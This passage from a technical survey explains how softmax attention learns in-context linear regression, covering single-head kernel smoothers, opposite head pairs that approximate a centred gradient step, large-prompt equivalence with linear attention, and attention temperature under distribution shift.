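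Matching a network's final predictions to a known method cannot answer that question. Yan and colleagues compared a trained 12-layer model with five iterative solvers for kernel ridge regression, and its late layers resembled the late iterations of all five, because all five converge to the same solution. A better test would be to check whether the label entries of the context tokens hold yᵢ − f₁(xᵢ) after the first layer, then change one entry and see whether the next layer's prediction moves as it would under a second step. A prediction outside the range of the labels, such as the limit of 0.85 when the smallest label is 1, is a behavioural sign, because no single smoothing step with a = 1 can produce it.

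Studying a one-layer model cannot settle this question, because the query reads the context labels only once, before any layer has changed them. The layer may also write residuals into the context tokens, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, but nothing reads them afterwards. Since the updated context entries have no effect on the loss, training on one-layer predictions does not push them towards the residuals. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore argue that the smoothing view is limited and arises from looking only at a single layer. They are right that a single layer cannot settle the question, but the one-step gradient view has the same limitation.

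## What does softmax attention learn when the task is linear regression?

A single softmax head trained on linear regression becomes a kernel smoother with a large output weight. With two or more heads, training produces smoothers with opposing effects, and the difference between them is almost exactly one step of gradient descent.

The tasks are the same as in the linear-attention theorems. Inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d directions, and labels are β·x plus noise of variance σ². Each entry of β has variance 1/d, so the noise-free label has variance 1 for any d. Always predicting zero therefore gives an error of 1 + σ² on noisy labels.

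### A single head averages near the origin and scales up

*In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) gave an early convergence proof for softmax attention on linear tasks. The inputs came from a small fixed set of mutually orthogonal vectors, so the prompt contained exact copies of the query. The trained head put its attention weight on those copies, in effect looking up the answer. The proof does not cover prompts in which no example matches the query.

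Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, settled this for Gaussian inputs, with d and n both large and in a fixed ratio. Gradient flow takes the head to M = wI with

w = 1/√d and a = √d / (1 + e(1 + σ²)d/n)

where a is the output weight and e is 2.718. As prompts get longer relative to d, the output weight approaches √d.

The large output weight, which seems odd for a smoother, compensates for shrinkage in the head's average. Weighting Gaussian points by exp(w x·q) shifts their mean from 0 to wq. In a long prompt, the weighted average of the labels is therefore roughly the function's value at wq. For a linear function this is w times the right answer, so an output weight of 1/w corrects the scale. The query is typically about √d from the origin, while wq is only about 1 from it, so the head averages labels near the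 origin and uses the linearity of the task to extrapolate to the query.

The value 1/√d comes from a trade-off. Unequal weights waste examples, and here the head's average is about as noisy as a plain average of n/exp(dw²) labels. Each label has variance 1 + σ², because the part of β·x that has nothing to do with the query acts as noise too. The error is then approximately

σ² + (1 − aw)² + a²(1 + σ²) exp(dw²)/n

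The middle term is the bias from scaling the prediction incorrectly. For a fixed product aw, the last term is proportional to exp(dw²)/w². This ratio is large when w is small, because the output weight has to amplify a weak signal along with its noise, and when w is large, because only a few examples influence the prediction. It is smallest at w = 1/√d, where it equals e·d.

He et al. trained such a head with d = 5, n = 40 and σ² = 0.1, and it ended with w ≈ 0.52 and a ≈ 1.42. The formulas give w ≈ 0.45 and a ≈ 1.63. Both are off by about 15%, which isn't surprising at d = 5. But the product aw, which sets the scale of the answer, is 0.74 in the trained head and 0.73 in the theory.

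The proof requires training to start with small weights and identical key and query matrices in each head. The loss then barely moves at first, drops sharply, and levels off. The slow start has the same cause as the trade-off above. While w is tiny, the signal is so faint that increasing w barely lowers the loss.

### What two or more heads learn

He and colleagues used the same settings for models with two, three and four heads. They started from random weights and trained with the Adam optimizer for 500,000 steps, using 256 prompts per step. Each head had its own full key, query, value and output matrices, and a mask kept the last token from attending to itself.

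In every model the matrices quickly simplified until two numbers described each head. The key–query matrix became wI, and the output depended only on the labels, with weight a. This is the same form as in the single-head case, so each head is a kernel smoother with its own w and a. The numbers followed three rules:

- Within a head, w and a have the same sign.
- Across heads, w has the same size, apart from its sign.
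- The output weights of all the heads add up to about zero.

In the two-head model, the values were w = 0.127 and a = 3.50 for one head and the exact opposites for the other. The four-head model had one positive head, two negative heads that shared the output weight of −3.5 between them, and one "dummy" head whose weights had shrunk to almost nothing. Whether a dummy head appeared varied with the random start. It made no difference to the result, since all the models with two or more heads computed nearly the same prediction:

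ŷ = a · [average of labels weighted by exp(w x·q)] − a · [average of labels weighted by exp(−w x·q)]

The negative head gives most weight to the examples that point away from the query and subtracts their labels. Linear attention subtracts those labels too, through negative weights that a single softmax head cannot have.

### From two averages to one gradient step

When w is small, this difference is a gradient step. Let sᵢ = xᵢ·q, and write ȳ and s̄ for the plain averages of the labels and scores. For small w, exp(w sᵢ) is close to 1 + w sᵢ, so the positive head's average is about

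(ȳ + (w/n) Σᵢ yᵢsᵢ) / (1 + w s̄) ≈ ȳ + (w/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)

The negative head's average is the same with −w in place of w. Subtracting removes ȳ, doubles the rest, and leaves

ŷ ≈ (2aw/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·q

This is the prediction after one gradient step of size η = 2aw from zero, with the mean x̄ subtracted from the inputs. He et al. call it debiased gradient descent. In long prompts x̄ is close to zero, so the step is nearly the ordinary one that linear attention takes.

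For the three points on the circle, two heads approximate the centred gradient step more closely when w is smaller. The points lie at 30°, 90° and 180° from the query, with labels 1, 2 and 4, and the centred gradient step with η = 1 predicts −0.940. Two heads with w = ±1 and a = ±0.5 return averages of 1.56 and 3.21, so they predict half the difference, −0.825. With w = ±0.1 and a = ±5, they predict −0.939. Each average must lie between 1 and 4, but the difference between them can be negative, so two heads can predict values outside the range of the labels, which one head cannot.

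He and colleagues prove that, for a fixed step size, the gap between the two heads and the gradient step is with high probability at most of order w·d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The true gap probably shrinks faster as w decreases, because the w² terms are the same in both heads' averages and cancel, leaving an error proportional to w² after multiplication by the output weight. In the circle example, reducing w tenfold cut the gap about a hundredfold.

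The same trick can copy any linear-attention layer by replacing each linear head with two softmax heads that have the same key, query and value matrices. One head multiplies its scores by w and its output by 1/(2w), and the other uses −w and −1/(2w). The copy leaves an error term that depends on the average token in the prompt, so it works well only if the tokens average to about zero. Gaussian inputs meet that condition, but token vectors in general may not.

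The cancellation removes any constant offset in the labels. If every label in the prompt is 5, both heads return 5 and the model predicts 0. This doesn't hurt accuracy here because the tasks have no offset, but the model would fail on the affine tasks of Collins and colleagues.

### Why training makes the scale small

Two heads could also form narrow windows, as one head does on steep nonlinear functions. On linear tasks the loss favours the opposite. He and colleagues approximate it for any number of heads by

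1 + σ² − 2 Σₕ aₕwₕ + (Σₕ aₕwₕ)² + ((1 + σ²)/n) Σₕ Σₖ aₕaₖ exp(d wₕwₖ)

The double sum measures how noisy the combined average is. Two heads that attend to the same examples have a large exp(d wₕwₖ), so their noise adds up if their output weights have the same sign and cancels if the signs are opposite. With one head, this is the formula from before. With a pair (w, a) and (−w, −a) and step size η = 2aw, it becomes

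σ² + (1 − η)² + η² ((1 + σ²)/n) · sinh(dw²)/w²

where sinh(u) = (exp(u) − exp(−u))/2. The last factor plays the same role as exp(dw²)/w² did for one head, but it behaves differently. It always rises with w, and as w goes to zero it falls to d. The best single head has e·d, so cancelling heads reduce the cost of noise by a factor of 2.7.

The difference comes from ȳ, the plain average of the labels. As w shrinks, each head's output is mostly ȳ, which carries no information about the query, and the growing output weight multiplies it. With two heads, the second subtracts ȳ, but a single head cannot remove it, so w must stay large enough for the signal to stand out.

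A second head with w = 0 would also subtract ȳ, but the noise factor would then be (exp(dw²) − 1)/w². For small w this is roughly d(1 + dw²/2), compared with d(1 + d²w⁴/6) for the opposite pair. The opposite pair has a lower noise factor at every nonzero w, though both factors approach d as w → 0.

The best step size in the limit is

η = 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/n)

For d = 5, n = 40 and σ² = 0.1, the best step size is 1/1.1375 = 0.879. The trained two-head model's step size is 2 × 0.1267 × 3.5006 = 0.887. Computing the error of the centred gradient step without the approximate loss gives the same formula for the best step size, so the approximation does not change the result here.

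Training stopped at w = 0.127 instead of going on to zero because shrinking w further would barely lower the loss. At that scale, sinh(dw²)/w² is only 0.1% above its limit. He and colleagues describe the loss as a "river valley" with a nearly flat floor, and report that the final w depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. The step size 2aw is much better determined than w or a alone.

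### How the pattern forms, and how much of it theorists have proved

The first two rules emerge early in training, and the third emerges later. When the weights start small, each step of gradient descent on the approximate loss adds a multiple of w to a and a multiple of a to w, so within each head the two drift towards the same sign. Another part of the gradient pushes all the output weights down if their sum is positive and up if it is negative, until the sum is about zero. The higher-order terms in the loss then make the scales equal. For a given step size and total size of the output weights, those terms are smallest when |w| is the same in every active head.

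In a simulation of gradient flow on the approximate loss with d = 5, two heads started at w = ±0.001 and grew to about ±0.57, well above their final magnitude. Then w shrank roughly as 1/√t, where t is training time, while a grew to compensate, keeping the step size nearly constant. Partway through training, the model therefore has a scale similar to that of a single trained head, and it closely matches gradient descent only later.

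The proofs cover less than the experiments. He et al. prove that small-w heads can imitate a centred gradient step. They also prove that, among models whose active heads share one scale and include both signs, the approximate loss is lowest as w goes to zero. Their analysis of the training path is partly heuristic and starts from two exactly opposite heads. No theorem shows that training from random weights on the true loss ends at this solution.

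The proven bound on the gap between the true and approximate losses is also loose. It is of order dH²n^(−1/5), where H is the number of heads. With d = 5, n = 40 and H = 2 this is about 9.6, nearly nine times the error from always answering zero, and it gets worse if d grows in proportion to n. The evidence for the approximation at realistic sizes is therefore numerical. He and colleagues plotted the two losses side by side and found good agreement, especially for small w and a. Since the trained models end up where the approximate loss predicts, I find little reason to doubt the main result, but the support for it comes more from the experiments than from the theorems.

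### How the errors compare

Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, had already proved that two softmax heads can reach a lower loss than one on long prompts. They analyze a family of two-head models controlled by a number c. At c = 1, the two heads match the best single head, but this is a local maximum of the loss, so some c between 0 and 1 gives a strictly lower loss. They also observed both positive and negative scales in two-head models, and no further gain from more than two heads.

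Their argument shows that a gap exists but not its size, which the approximate loss can estimate. With d = 5, n = 40 and σ² = 0.1, the best single head has an error of about 0.37 and the best pair about 0.22. No method can get below the noise variance of 0.1, so the avoidable error falls from about 0.27 to 0.12.

The trained models are consistent with this account. He and colleagues tested them on prompts of many lengths. The error curves for two, three and four heads coincided with each other and with the curves for ordinary and centred gradient descent. These curves were clearly below the single head's but above the curve for ridge regression, which is Bayes-optimal here with penalty λ = dσ².

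He and colleagues bound the distance from ridge regression. Suppose that d and n grow with a fixed ratio ξ = d/n, that the noise variance is positive, and that σ² + 1/ξ is above 1, which always holds when there are at least as many examples as dimensions. Then the error of the best centred gradient step is at most

1 + 1 / (σ² (1 + ξσ²)(1 + σ² + 1/ξ))

times the Bayes-optimal error. For ξ = 1/8 and σ² = 0.1, the bound is 2.09 and the actual ratio is 1.94 (0.221 against 0.114).

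The factor of two understates the gap between the gradient step and ridge regression, because much of both errors is noise that no method can predict. Without that noise, the gradient step has an error of 0.121 and ridge regression 0.014, almost nine times less. Longer prompts don't close this gap, because the ratio of avoidable errors tends to (1 + σ²)/σ², or 11 in this case. The bound also becomes weak when the labels are less noisy. At σ² = 0.01 it allows the total errors to differ by a factor of 12, and they actually differ by a factor of 10.7. A layer with several softmax heads therefore has the same main weakness as a single linear head, which is that one gradient step is a poor way to solve a regression problem.

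### Longer prompts than in training

Softmax attention handles changes in prompt length better than linear attention, because its normalization adjusts to any n, while a linear head's weights suit only the length used in training.

He et al. trained softmax and linear attention models on prompts of 40 examples and tested them on prompts of 10 to 100. The softmax models' error kept falling as prompts grew, with one head or several, while the linear models' error started to rise beyond 40 examples. The table uses the exact error formulas for a gradient step to show how large this effect should be. The softmax pair takes a centred step of size 0.887 at every length, while the linear head keeps the total weight that is best for 40 examples. The ridge figures come from the large-size formula.

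| Examples in the prompt | Softmax pair | Linear head | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.72 | 0.11 |

At 100 examples, the linear head does worse than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1.10. The head overshoots because its effective step size has grown to 2.15. Its error is lowest at about 43 examples, which matches the turning point in the experiment.

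The softmax pair adapts only partly to prompt length. The best step size also depends on n, rising towards 1 as the prompt grows, but the trained weights fix the step size at 0.887. For very long prompts, the predictions are therefore about 11% too small, and the error levels off near 0.113 instead of 0.1. This loss is minor compared with the linear head's.

### Does it have to be an exponential?

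The derivation used only two properties of softmax: it divides by the sum of the weights, and the exponential is nearly linear near zero. Any other function with these properties should give the same result. He and colleagues tested this by replacing exp(u) in a two-head model with 1 + Cu, (1 + Cu)² and 1 + tanh(u), with C between 0.5 and 1, and still dividing by the sum.

Every model learned one positive and one negative head. The values of w ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 and those of a from 1.7 to 3.5. The step size, computed from the slope of the function at zero, varied much less. It was 0.88 for 1 + Cu, the same as for the exponential, and between 1.00 and 1.01 for the other two functions.

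He and colleagues read these values as all close to 1, but the theory predicts 0.879. The measured values are larger probably because the slope at zero overstates the step that these heads take. Tanh flattens as scores grow, and the sum of the squared weights increases with the spread of the scores, which shrinks the output. A rough correction for either effect brings the step size down to about 0.9.

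The exponential matters little on linear tasks because the heads work in the range where it is nearly linear. Its fast growth was essential in the task Duranthon and colleagues studied, which required picking out one relevant token.

### Correlated inputs

When input coordinates are correlated, a plain gradient step is no longer the best single step. He and colleagues trained two heads on five-dimensional inputs in which neighbouring coordinates had a correlation of 0.5, coordinates two apart 0.25, and so on. The two heads were still opposites, but the key–query matrix was now wΩ, where Ω is not a multiple of the identity. The same expansion as before gives a preconditioned gradient step, in which Ω rescales the inputs.

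If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the best preconditioner for a single ordinary gradient step is the inverse of

(1 + 1/n) Σ + ((tr Σ + dσ²)/n) I

where tr Σ is the sum of the input variances. Without noise, this is the preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues found for linear attention. He and colleagues conjecture that the softmax heads learn it too. One detail supports them. In the plain inverse of Σ, the entries linking coordinates two apart are exactly zero, while the best preconditioner has small nonzero entries there, and so does the learned matrix. With 40 examples the two candidates are close, however, and a comparison of heat maps from one setting is thin evidence for choosing between them.

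### Several labels at once

Each input can also come with several labels, each with its own linear function. He and colleagues used six-dimensional inputs and two labels. The first label depended on coordinates 1 to 4 and the second on coordinates 3 to 6, so they shared coordinates 3 and 4. What the model learned depended on how many heads it had:

- One head became a single smoother for both labels, with a scale of about 0.5 on the shared coordinates and 0.42 on the others.
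- Two heads became an opposite pair that took one compromise gradient step for both labels, again with slightly more weight on the shared coordinates.
- Four heads split into two opposite pairs. Each pair served one label and ignored the coordinates that did not affect it.
- With three heads, every head contributed to both labels. One of them acted as a positive head for the second label and a negative head for the first.

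The three-head model still came close to two separate gradient steps, one for each label. He and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that the model packs several functions into fewer components, and they expect it whenever there are more than two heads but fewer than two per label.

Three heads are enough for two labels. Each label gets one head, with a small w on the coordinates that matter for that label, and a third head with w = 0 subtracts the plain average of both labels. By the expansion above, each label then gets its own gradient step as w shrinks. The same construction handles N labels with N + 1 heads, so two heads per label are not necessary. The trained model divides the computation among its heads differently, and the extra heads in larger models still reduce the error slightly at any nonzero scale.

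Chen and colleagues' theorem also covers several labels, and at first seems to contradict these results. In their setting, the labels depend on separate sets of coordinates, and there are at least as many heads as labels. Each label ends up with a single head with w = 1/√dᵢ, where dᵢ is the number of coordinates that matter for that label. The output weights of any spare heads go to zero instead of turning negative to form pairs.

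The difference comes from the starting weights. In the proof by Chen and colleagues, each head starts with identical key and query matrices, and gradient flow keeps them matched. The scale w is then a square and cannot become negative, so no head can turn into the opposite of another. With random starting weights, half of the heads can begin with a negative scale, and the opposite pairs form. Chen and colleagues also show that, within a class of models with a certain symmetry, their solution is optimal up to a constant factor when there is one head per label. This is consistent with the approximate loss, under which the avoidable error of a single smoother is at most e times that of an opposite pair.

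## When do results proved for linear attention hold for softmax attention?

Results about linear attention carry over to softmax attention in two situations. If the context inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, softmax and linear heads make the same predictions once the prompt is long enough, for any fixed M. If M is small, the exponential is almost linear, and two opposite softmax heads can copy a linear head, except that they also centre the inputs. Outside these cases, softmax and linear heads can disagree completely, even on infinitely long prompts.

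### Gaussian inputs in an infinitely long prompt

With infinitely many examples, a sum over context points becomes an average over the distribution of the inputs. Softmax multiplies the density at each input x by exp(x·u), where u = Mq, and divides by the total. For standard Gaussian inputs the density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), and completing the square gives

exp(x·u) · exp(−‖x‖²/2) = exp(‖u‖²/2) · exp(−‖x − u‖²/2)

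The first factor on the right does not depend on x, so it cancels in the division and leaves the same Gaussian with its centre moved to u. If the inputs have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the centre moves from m to m + Σu and the covariance stays the same.

A larger M therefore moves the averaging region farther out without narrowing it. This matches the earlier description of a softmax head as a Gaussian smoother that gives extra weight to long inputs. At w = 1 the extra weight exactly offsets the rarity of long inputs, so the head averages around q as if the inputs were spread evenly.

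For a linear task with labels β·x plus noise and inputs of mean zero, the average label around the new centre is β·Σu, and the prediction is

ŷ = a β·ΣMq

Linear attention with output weight a/n has the same limit for every M, because the average of yᵢxᵢ tends to Σβ. In this limit, both heads give the exact answer when aM is the inverse of Σ.

Finite prompts can be far from this limit. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and standard Gaussian, the label equals the input, w = 3 and the query is 2. The limiting average is 6, but the head's average cannot exceed the largest input in the prompt, which is typically about 3.2 for 1,000 draws. Only about one draw in a billion exceeds 6.

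### How long is long enough?

Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, bound the gap between a finite prompt and the infinite one. Their bound covers all sub-Gaussian tokens, meaning tokens whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with some standard deviation s. Apart from constants, logarithms and a term that vanishes much faster, the expected squared gap is at most

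n^(−1/3) + n^(−1/(192 s²‖M‖²))

where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches a vector, and s is at least 1.

The two terms come from treating short and long queries separately. For a query below a certain length, the sums in the numerator and denominator of softmax are close to their averages. For a longer query, a few context points dominate both sums, and the proof uses only the facts that the output cannot be larger than the largest value in the prompt and that such queries are rare. The cutoff grows only like the square root of ln n, so long queries become rare slowly as n increases.

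The second exponent is tiny unless M is small. When s = 1 and M is the identity, the exponent is 1/192, so halving that term takes 2¹⁹² times as many examples. For the trained two-head model of He and colleagues, where w = 0.127, the exponent is about 0.32. The bound also gets worse as the dimension d grows, because the hidden constants grow exponentially with d and, in the regression tasks that Boursier and Boyer study, the label variance grows in proportion to d, which raises s.

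Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, get better exponents for a different quantity, the error in statistics of the outputs, such as their mean over all tokens. For standard Gaussian tokens and M = wI, this error falls as n^(−1/(2(1+w²))). Halving it takes about 4 times as many tokens at w = 0.127, 16 times as many at w = 1 and a million times as many at w = 3. Simulations in four dimensions matched this formula closely, although Bohbot and colleagues have not ruled out that the error falls faster. Their guarantee for general sub-Gaussian tokens is much weaker, with an exponent of 1/66 at w = 1.

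For any single query, the error in both analyses falls at the usual rate of about 1/√n. Averaging over all queries produces the slow rates, because the constant multiplying this rate grows exponentially with the query's squared length.

Bohbot and colleagues also found slow convergence rates in real language models. In BigBird, a 12-layer model for long documents, the error exponents were below 1/2 and fell as M and the spread of the tokens grew. They also had a version of the model classify scientific papers while each token attended to a random sample of the others. With about a quarter of the tokens, accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for full attention, and doubling the sample added only 0.7 points. These tests measure how fast softmax approaches its own infinite-prompt limit, which need not match linear attention because word tokens are not Gaussian.

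### Carrying over the training dynamics

Even if outputs agree at fixed weights, training may lead to different weights. Boursier and Boyer therefore prove similar bounds for the gradients with respect to M and the value matrix. They use these bounds to compare gradient flow from the same starting weights on prompts of length n and on infinitely long prompts.

If n is large, the gradients are nearly equal, so the two runs stay close for any fixed length of time. If that time is long enough, the infinite-prompt run ends close to its final weights. The finite-prompt run then has almost the same loss, and gradient flow never raises the loss afterwards. So the final loss on long prompts is at most slightly above that on infinite ones, provided that the weights in the infinite-prompt run stay bounded. The theorem doesn't specify how long the prompts must be.

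For linear regression with centred Gaussian inputs, training softmax attention on infinitely long prompts is the same as training linear attention, which Zhang and colleagues had already analysed. Boursier and Boyer conclude that one softmax head gets as close as desired to the Bayes-optimal error if it is trained on long enough prompts, starting from small and suitably structured weights. Their result allows correlated inputs, unlike the proof by Chen and colleagues. In the limit, M is proportional to the inverse of the input covariance, so the head corrects for the correlations.

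For uncorrelated inputs, the limiting weights on an infinite prompt are w = d^(−1/4) and a = d^(1/4), while Chen and colleagues found w = 1/√d and an output weight approaching √d. In five dimensions, w is 0.67 in the first result and 0.45 in the second. The results do not conflict, because the loss on an infinite prompt depends only on the product aw, which is 1 in both cases, and the starting weights determine how that product splits between a and w. On a finite prompt, the noise term in the loss pushes w towards 1/√d, so a long training run should slowly drift there. This is consistent with the theorem, which keeps the weights of the two runs close only up to a finite time.

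The equivalence also holds only in absolute error. As prompts grow, the avoidable errors of a single softmax head and a gradient step both shrink to zero, but the softmax head's error remains about 2.7 times as large. With d = 5, n = 1,000 and noise variance 0.1, the error is about 0.015 for the softmax head and 0.0055 for the gradient step.

Experiments by Boursier and Boyer agree with this. They trained softmax and linear heads on five-dimensional inputs for 500,000 steps, using the same starting weights and prompts. Linear attention, with its output divided by n, had the lower error at every prompt length, but the gap narrowed as prompts grew, and both errors approached the noise level. The two models' weights also stayed closer together during training when prompts were longer. The pattern was the same for correlated inputs, though training converged more slowly and followed a more erratic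 path on short prompts. Linear heads sometimes failed to train and needed a new random start. Each model was tested at the prompt length it was trained on, so the experiments do not show softmax's advantage on longer prompts.

### Where the limit is not linear

The results for linear and softmax attention no longer match when the inputs are not Gaussian, the functions are not linear, or M grows with the prompt.

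Suppose the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the label equals the input. In a long prompt, the softmax average is coth(u) − 1/u, where q is the query and u = wq, while linear attention gives u/3. At w = 3, the softmax averages for queries of 0.5 and 1 are 0.44 and 0.67, while linear attention gives 0.5 and 1. No output weight can make these softmax averages proportional to the query. At w = 0.3, they are 0.050 and 0.099, which are nearly proportional. A small w therefore makes softmax attention nearly linear in the query even though the inputs are not Gaussian.

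Boursier and Boyer's training theorem still covers such inputs, since they are sub-Gaussian. But the infinite-prompt model is now a nonlinear function of the query, so existing analyses of linear attention no longer apply to it.

Linear and softmax attention disagree more on nonlinear functions, even with Gaussian inputs. Suppose the labels are cos(x + b), with a new random shift b for each prompt. The average of this function over a Gaussian of variance 1 centred at u is 0.61 cos(u + b). A softmax head with w = 1 and a = 1.65 therefore gives exactly the right answer for every b in an infinitely long prompt. Linear attention returns a straight line through the origin with a slope proportional to sin b, so it predicts zero everywhere when b = 0.

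The limit also assumes that M stays fixed as the prompt grows, but Collins and colleagues found that the best w grows with n on nonlinear tasks. The noise term in the approximate loss for Gaussian inputs contains exp(dw²)/n, which is small only if dw² is well below ln n. For d = 5 and n = 1,000, w must be well below 1.2, and increasing n to a million raises this bound only to 1.7.

Bohbot and colleagues worked out the extreme case for one-dimensional Gaussian tokens, with w so large that positive queries attend only to the largest token and negative queries only to the smallest. The largest and smallest tokens nearly cancel in the average over all queries, which converges to zero as the number of tokens n grows. But its average distance from zero falls only as 1/√(ln n), and is still about 0.19 for 1,000 tokens and 0.13 for a million. They also give an example with heavy-tailed tokens in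 which the average does not converge at all.

### Shifted inputs and attention temperature

Linear attention also misses some of what happens when test prompts differ from the training prompts. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, study this with an "approximate softmax", which replaces the exponential with its straight-line approximation at zero but keeps the normalization. With score sᵢ, mean score s̄ and temperature τ, context point i gets the weight

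(1/n) · (1 + (sᵢ − s̄)/τ)

These weights always add to one, as softmax weights do, but they can be negative. For the three points on the circle, the approximation predicts 2.239 at w = 0.1, and softmax predicts 2.240. At w = 1 the approximation predicts 1.39 instead of 1.56. At w = 3 it gives the farthest point a weight of −0.62 and predicts −0.49 instead of 1.08.

Subtracting the mean score makes the weights insensitive to a shift in the mean of the inputs. Suppose one-dimensional inputs have variance 1, the labels are βx, and the mean moves from 0 to 2 at test time. Linear attention uses the average of yᵢxᵢ, which changes from β to 5β, so its predictions become five times too large. With centred inputs, the average is still β.

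A real softmax head also centres the inputs, but it adds the mean label multiplied by *a*, which is 2*a*β in this example. Cancelling this term takes two opposite heads. Demir and Doğan instead make it negligible by giving the model a tiny output weight and a huge M, about d times the identity. This choice makes the approximation inaccurate. For d = 50, as in most of their simulations, the scores have a standard deviation of about 350, so a true softmax would give nearly all the weight to one example, while the approximate version assigns large positive and negative weights. Their theory is therefore better read as a theory of centred gradient steps, which a pair of opposite heads with small M can carry out.

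Read that way, it gives a useful formula. The prediction is a step divided by τ, so the error has the form A/τ² − B/τ + C, and the best temperature is 2A/B. Suppose training uses inputs and task weights of variance 1. If the test inputs have variance v, the test task weights have variance b, and the label noise has variance σ², then the best temperature is about

τ = v(1 + d/n) + σ²/(bn)

This is the reciprocal of the best gradient step size. With v = 1 and b = 1/d, it equals 1 + (1 + σ²)d/n, the reciprocal of the step size that He and colleagues found in their two-head models.

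Under the formula, temperature should rise in proportion to the input variance, and noise matters less as the prompt grows. The formula also corrects the failure that Zhang and colleagues found when every input doubles, because the variance quadruples and a temperature of 4 cancels the overshoot. For centred Gaussian inputs, the infinite-prompt limit supports this correction for softmax attention itself, since dividing M by τ divides the limiting prediction by τ.

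A single temperature cannot fully correct for a change in the shape of the covariance. If the variance doubles in one of two directions, the best temperature on a long prompt is 1.8. This temperature lowers the error from 67% to 7% of the error from always predicting zero, and a longer prompt cannot remove the remaining 7%.

Linear attention can make the same correction by rescaling its output. But it doesn't capture how temperature in a softmax head also changes the number of examples that contribute to the average, and therefore how much noise remains in the output.

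The simulations of Demir and Doğan match the formula closely, but most of them use the approximate model itself. A stronger test used the 12-layer GPT-2-style model that Garg and colleagues had trained on linear regression, which has ordinary softmax attention. When the input variance tripled, the model's error no longer fell steadily as prompts grew. Adjusting the temperature in every layer reduced the problem. (The abstract says that GPT-2 was tested on question answering, but the experiment in the appendix is linear regression.)

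They also tested Llama-2-7B on science questions from the SciQ data set. The prompts contained worked examples, some with wrong but related answers, such as "tissues" where the right answer was "cells". A higher attention temperature increased the share of exactly correct answers, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong examples. Demir and Doğan chose the temperature with what they call a preliminary rule of thumb, based on the mean and variance of the attention scores.

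This result fits their formula, where noise raises the best temperature. It fits the kernel-smoother account equally well, since Collins and colleagues proved that the best window is wider when labels are noisier. The rule of thumb has weaker support, because in the regression theory the ratio of score variance to score mean does not depend on label noise. The noise appears only in a correction term that shrinks as the prompt grows.

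### Linear attention with learned features

Engineers use linear attention to save computation, usually applying a feature map φ to the inputs first. The score is then φ(x)·φ(q), which can be a nonlinear function of x and q. The model can summarize the context once and reuse the summary for every query, so the computation grows linearly with prompt length instead of quadratically.

With enough features, such a score can imitate a Gaussian window. In one dimension,

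exp(−λ²(x − q)²) = exp(−λ²x²) · exp(−λ²q²) · Σₖ (2λ²xq)ᵏ/k!

Every term in the sum is a function of x times a function of q, so each one needs only one feature. When the window is wide (small λ), a few terms approximate the sum well. For example, if 2λ²xq = 1, the first four terms add up to 2.67, and the full sum is 2.72.

Liu and Zhou (2026) use this idea to derive error bounds in *Ghost in the Kernel*. Their model computes features with small neural networks and imitates attention with a Gaussian kernel, without dividing the weights by their sum. They assume that the window is wide in most input directions, that the input distribution is not too far from Gaussian, and that the target is a suitably smooth function of the kernel features. Under these assumptions, there is a model of this kind with about 2k hidden units whose squared error is of order 1/k.

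They also bound the error of the model that best fits N training contexts. The bound falls as a power of N whose exponent does not depend on the input dimension, though the constants do. The exponent is 1/4 in a moderate case and approaches 1/2 when the windows widen very quickly from one direction to the next. The theorem requires N³ tokens per context, so 100 contexts need a million tokens each. It applies to the model with the lowest training loss and does not show that gradient descent finds it.

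Liu and Zhou's theorems do not apply directly to in-context regression, because their context contains inputs without labels and the model must infer the task from the distribution of the inputs. In the regression tasks here, the experimenter draws the function independently of the inputs, so unlabelled inputs give no information about it. The theorems do show, more narrowly, that a linear head fails on curved functions because it uses raw dot products as scores, and that a feature map can fix this.

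### Which results carry over

The table sorts the main one-layer results. "Long Gaussian prompts" means that the inputs have mean zero, M is fixed, and the prompt is long enough for the infinite-prompt limit to be accurate.

| Result for linear attention | With softmax attention | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Some weights make one layer take a gradient step (von Oswald and colleagues) | Carries over | Two opposite heads with small M take the step on centred inputs, as accurately as desired |
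| Trained weights suit only the input spread seen in training (Zhang and colleagues) | Carries over | M is fixed after training, so a new spread gives predictions of the wrong size |
| Gradient flow reaches the lowest possible loss (Zhang and colleagues) | Under conditions | Boursier and Boyer prove it approximately for long Gaussian prompts and suitable starting weights |
| The best layer for linear tasks takes one gradient step (Ahn and colleagues; Mahankali and colleagues) | Under conditions | Needs two or more heads, or long Gaussian prompts; the evidence for two heads is mainly experimental |
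| Rescaling the output corrects a change in input variance | Under conditions | Temperature does this for opposite heads with small M and for long Gaussian prompts |
| On nonlinear tasks, the best head still fits a linear function (Mahankali and colleagues) | Fails | Softmax averages labels over a region, so its prediction can curve with the query |
| One head cannot reproduce constant functions (Collins and colleagues) | Fails | Softmax weights add to one, so a head with a = 1 returns the constant |
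| Error rises on prompts longer than those in training (He and colleagues) | Fails | Softmax divides by the sum of its weights, which grows with the prompt |
| A shift in the input mean distorts the predictions (Demir and Doğan) | Fails | Normalization centres the inputs, though only opposite heads also cancel the mean label |

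## What changes when layers are stacked?

With several layers, a transformer can combine the two algorithms that one-layer theory treats separately. It can weight the examples by their distance from the query and then run gradient descent on the weighted examples. Softmax isn't necessary for this, because other parts of the network can compute the weights.

There is much less theory about what deep networks learn in training. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), earlier work on how softmax attention trains covers only single layers, except for two papers on discrete sequences that train one layer at a time. The evidence for deep networks consists of constructions, which prove that suitable weights exist, and experiments on trained models.

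### Depth on linear tasks

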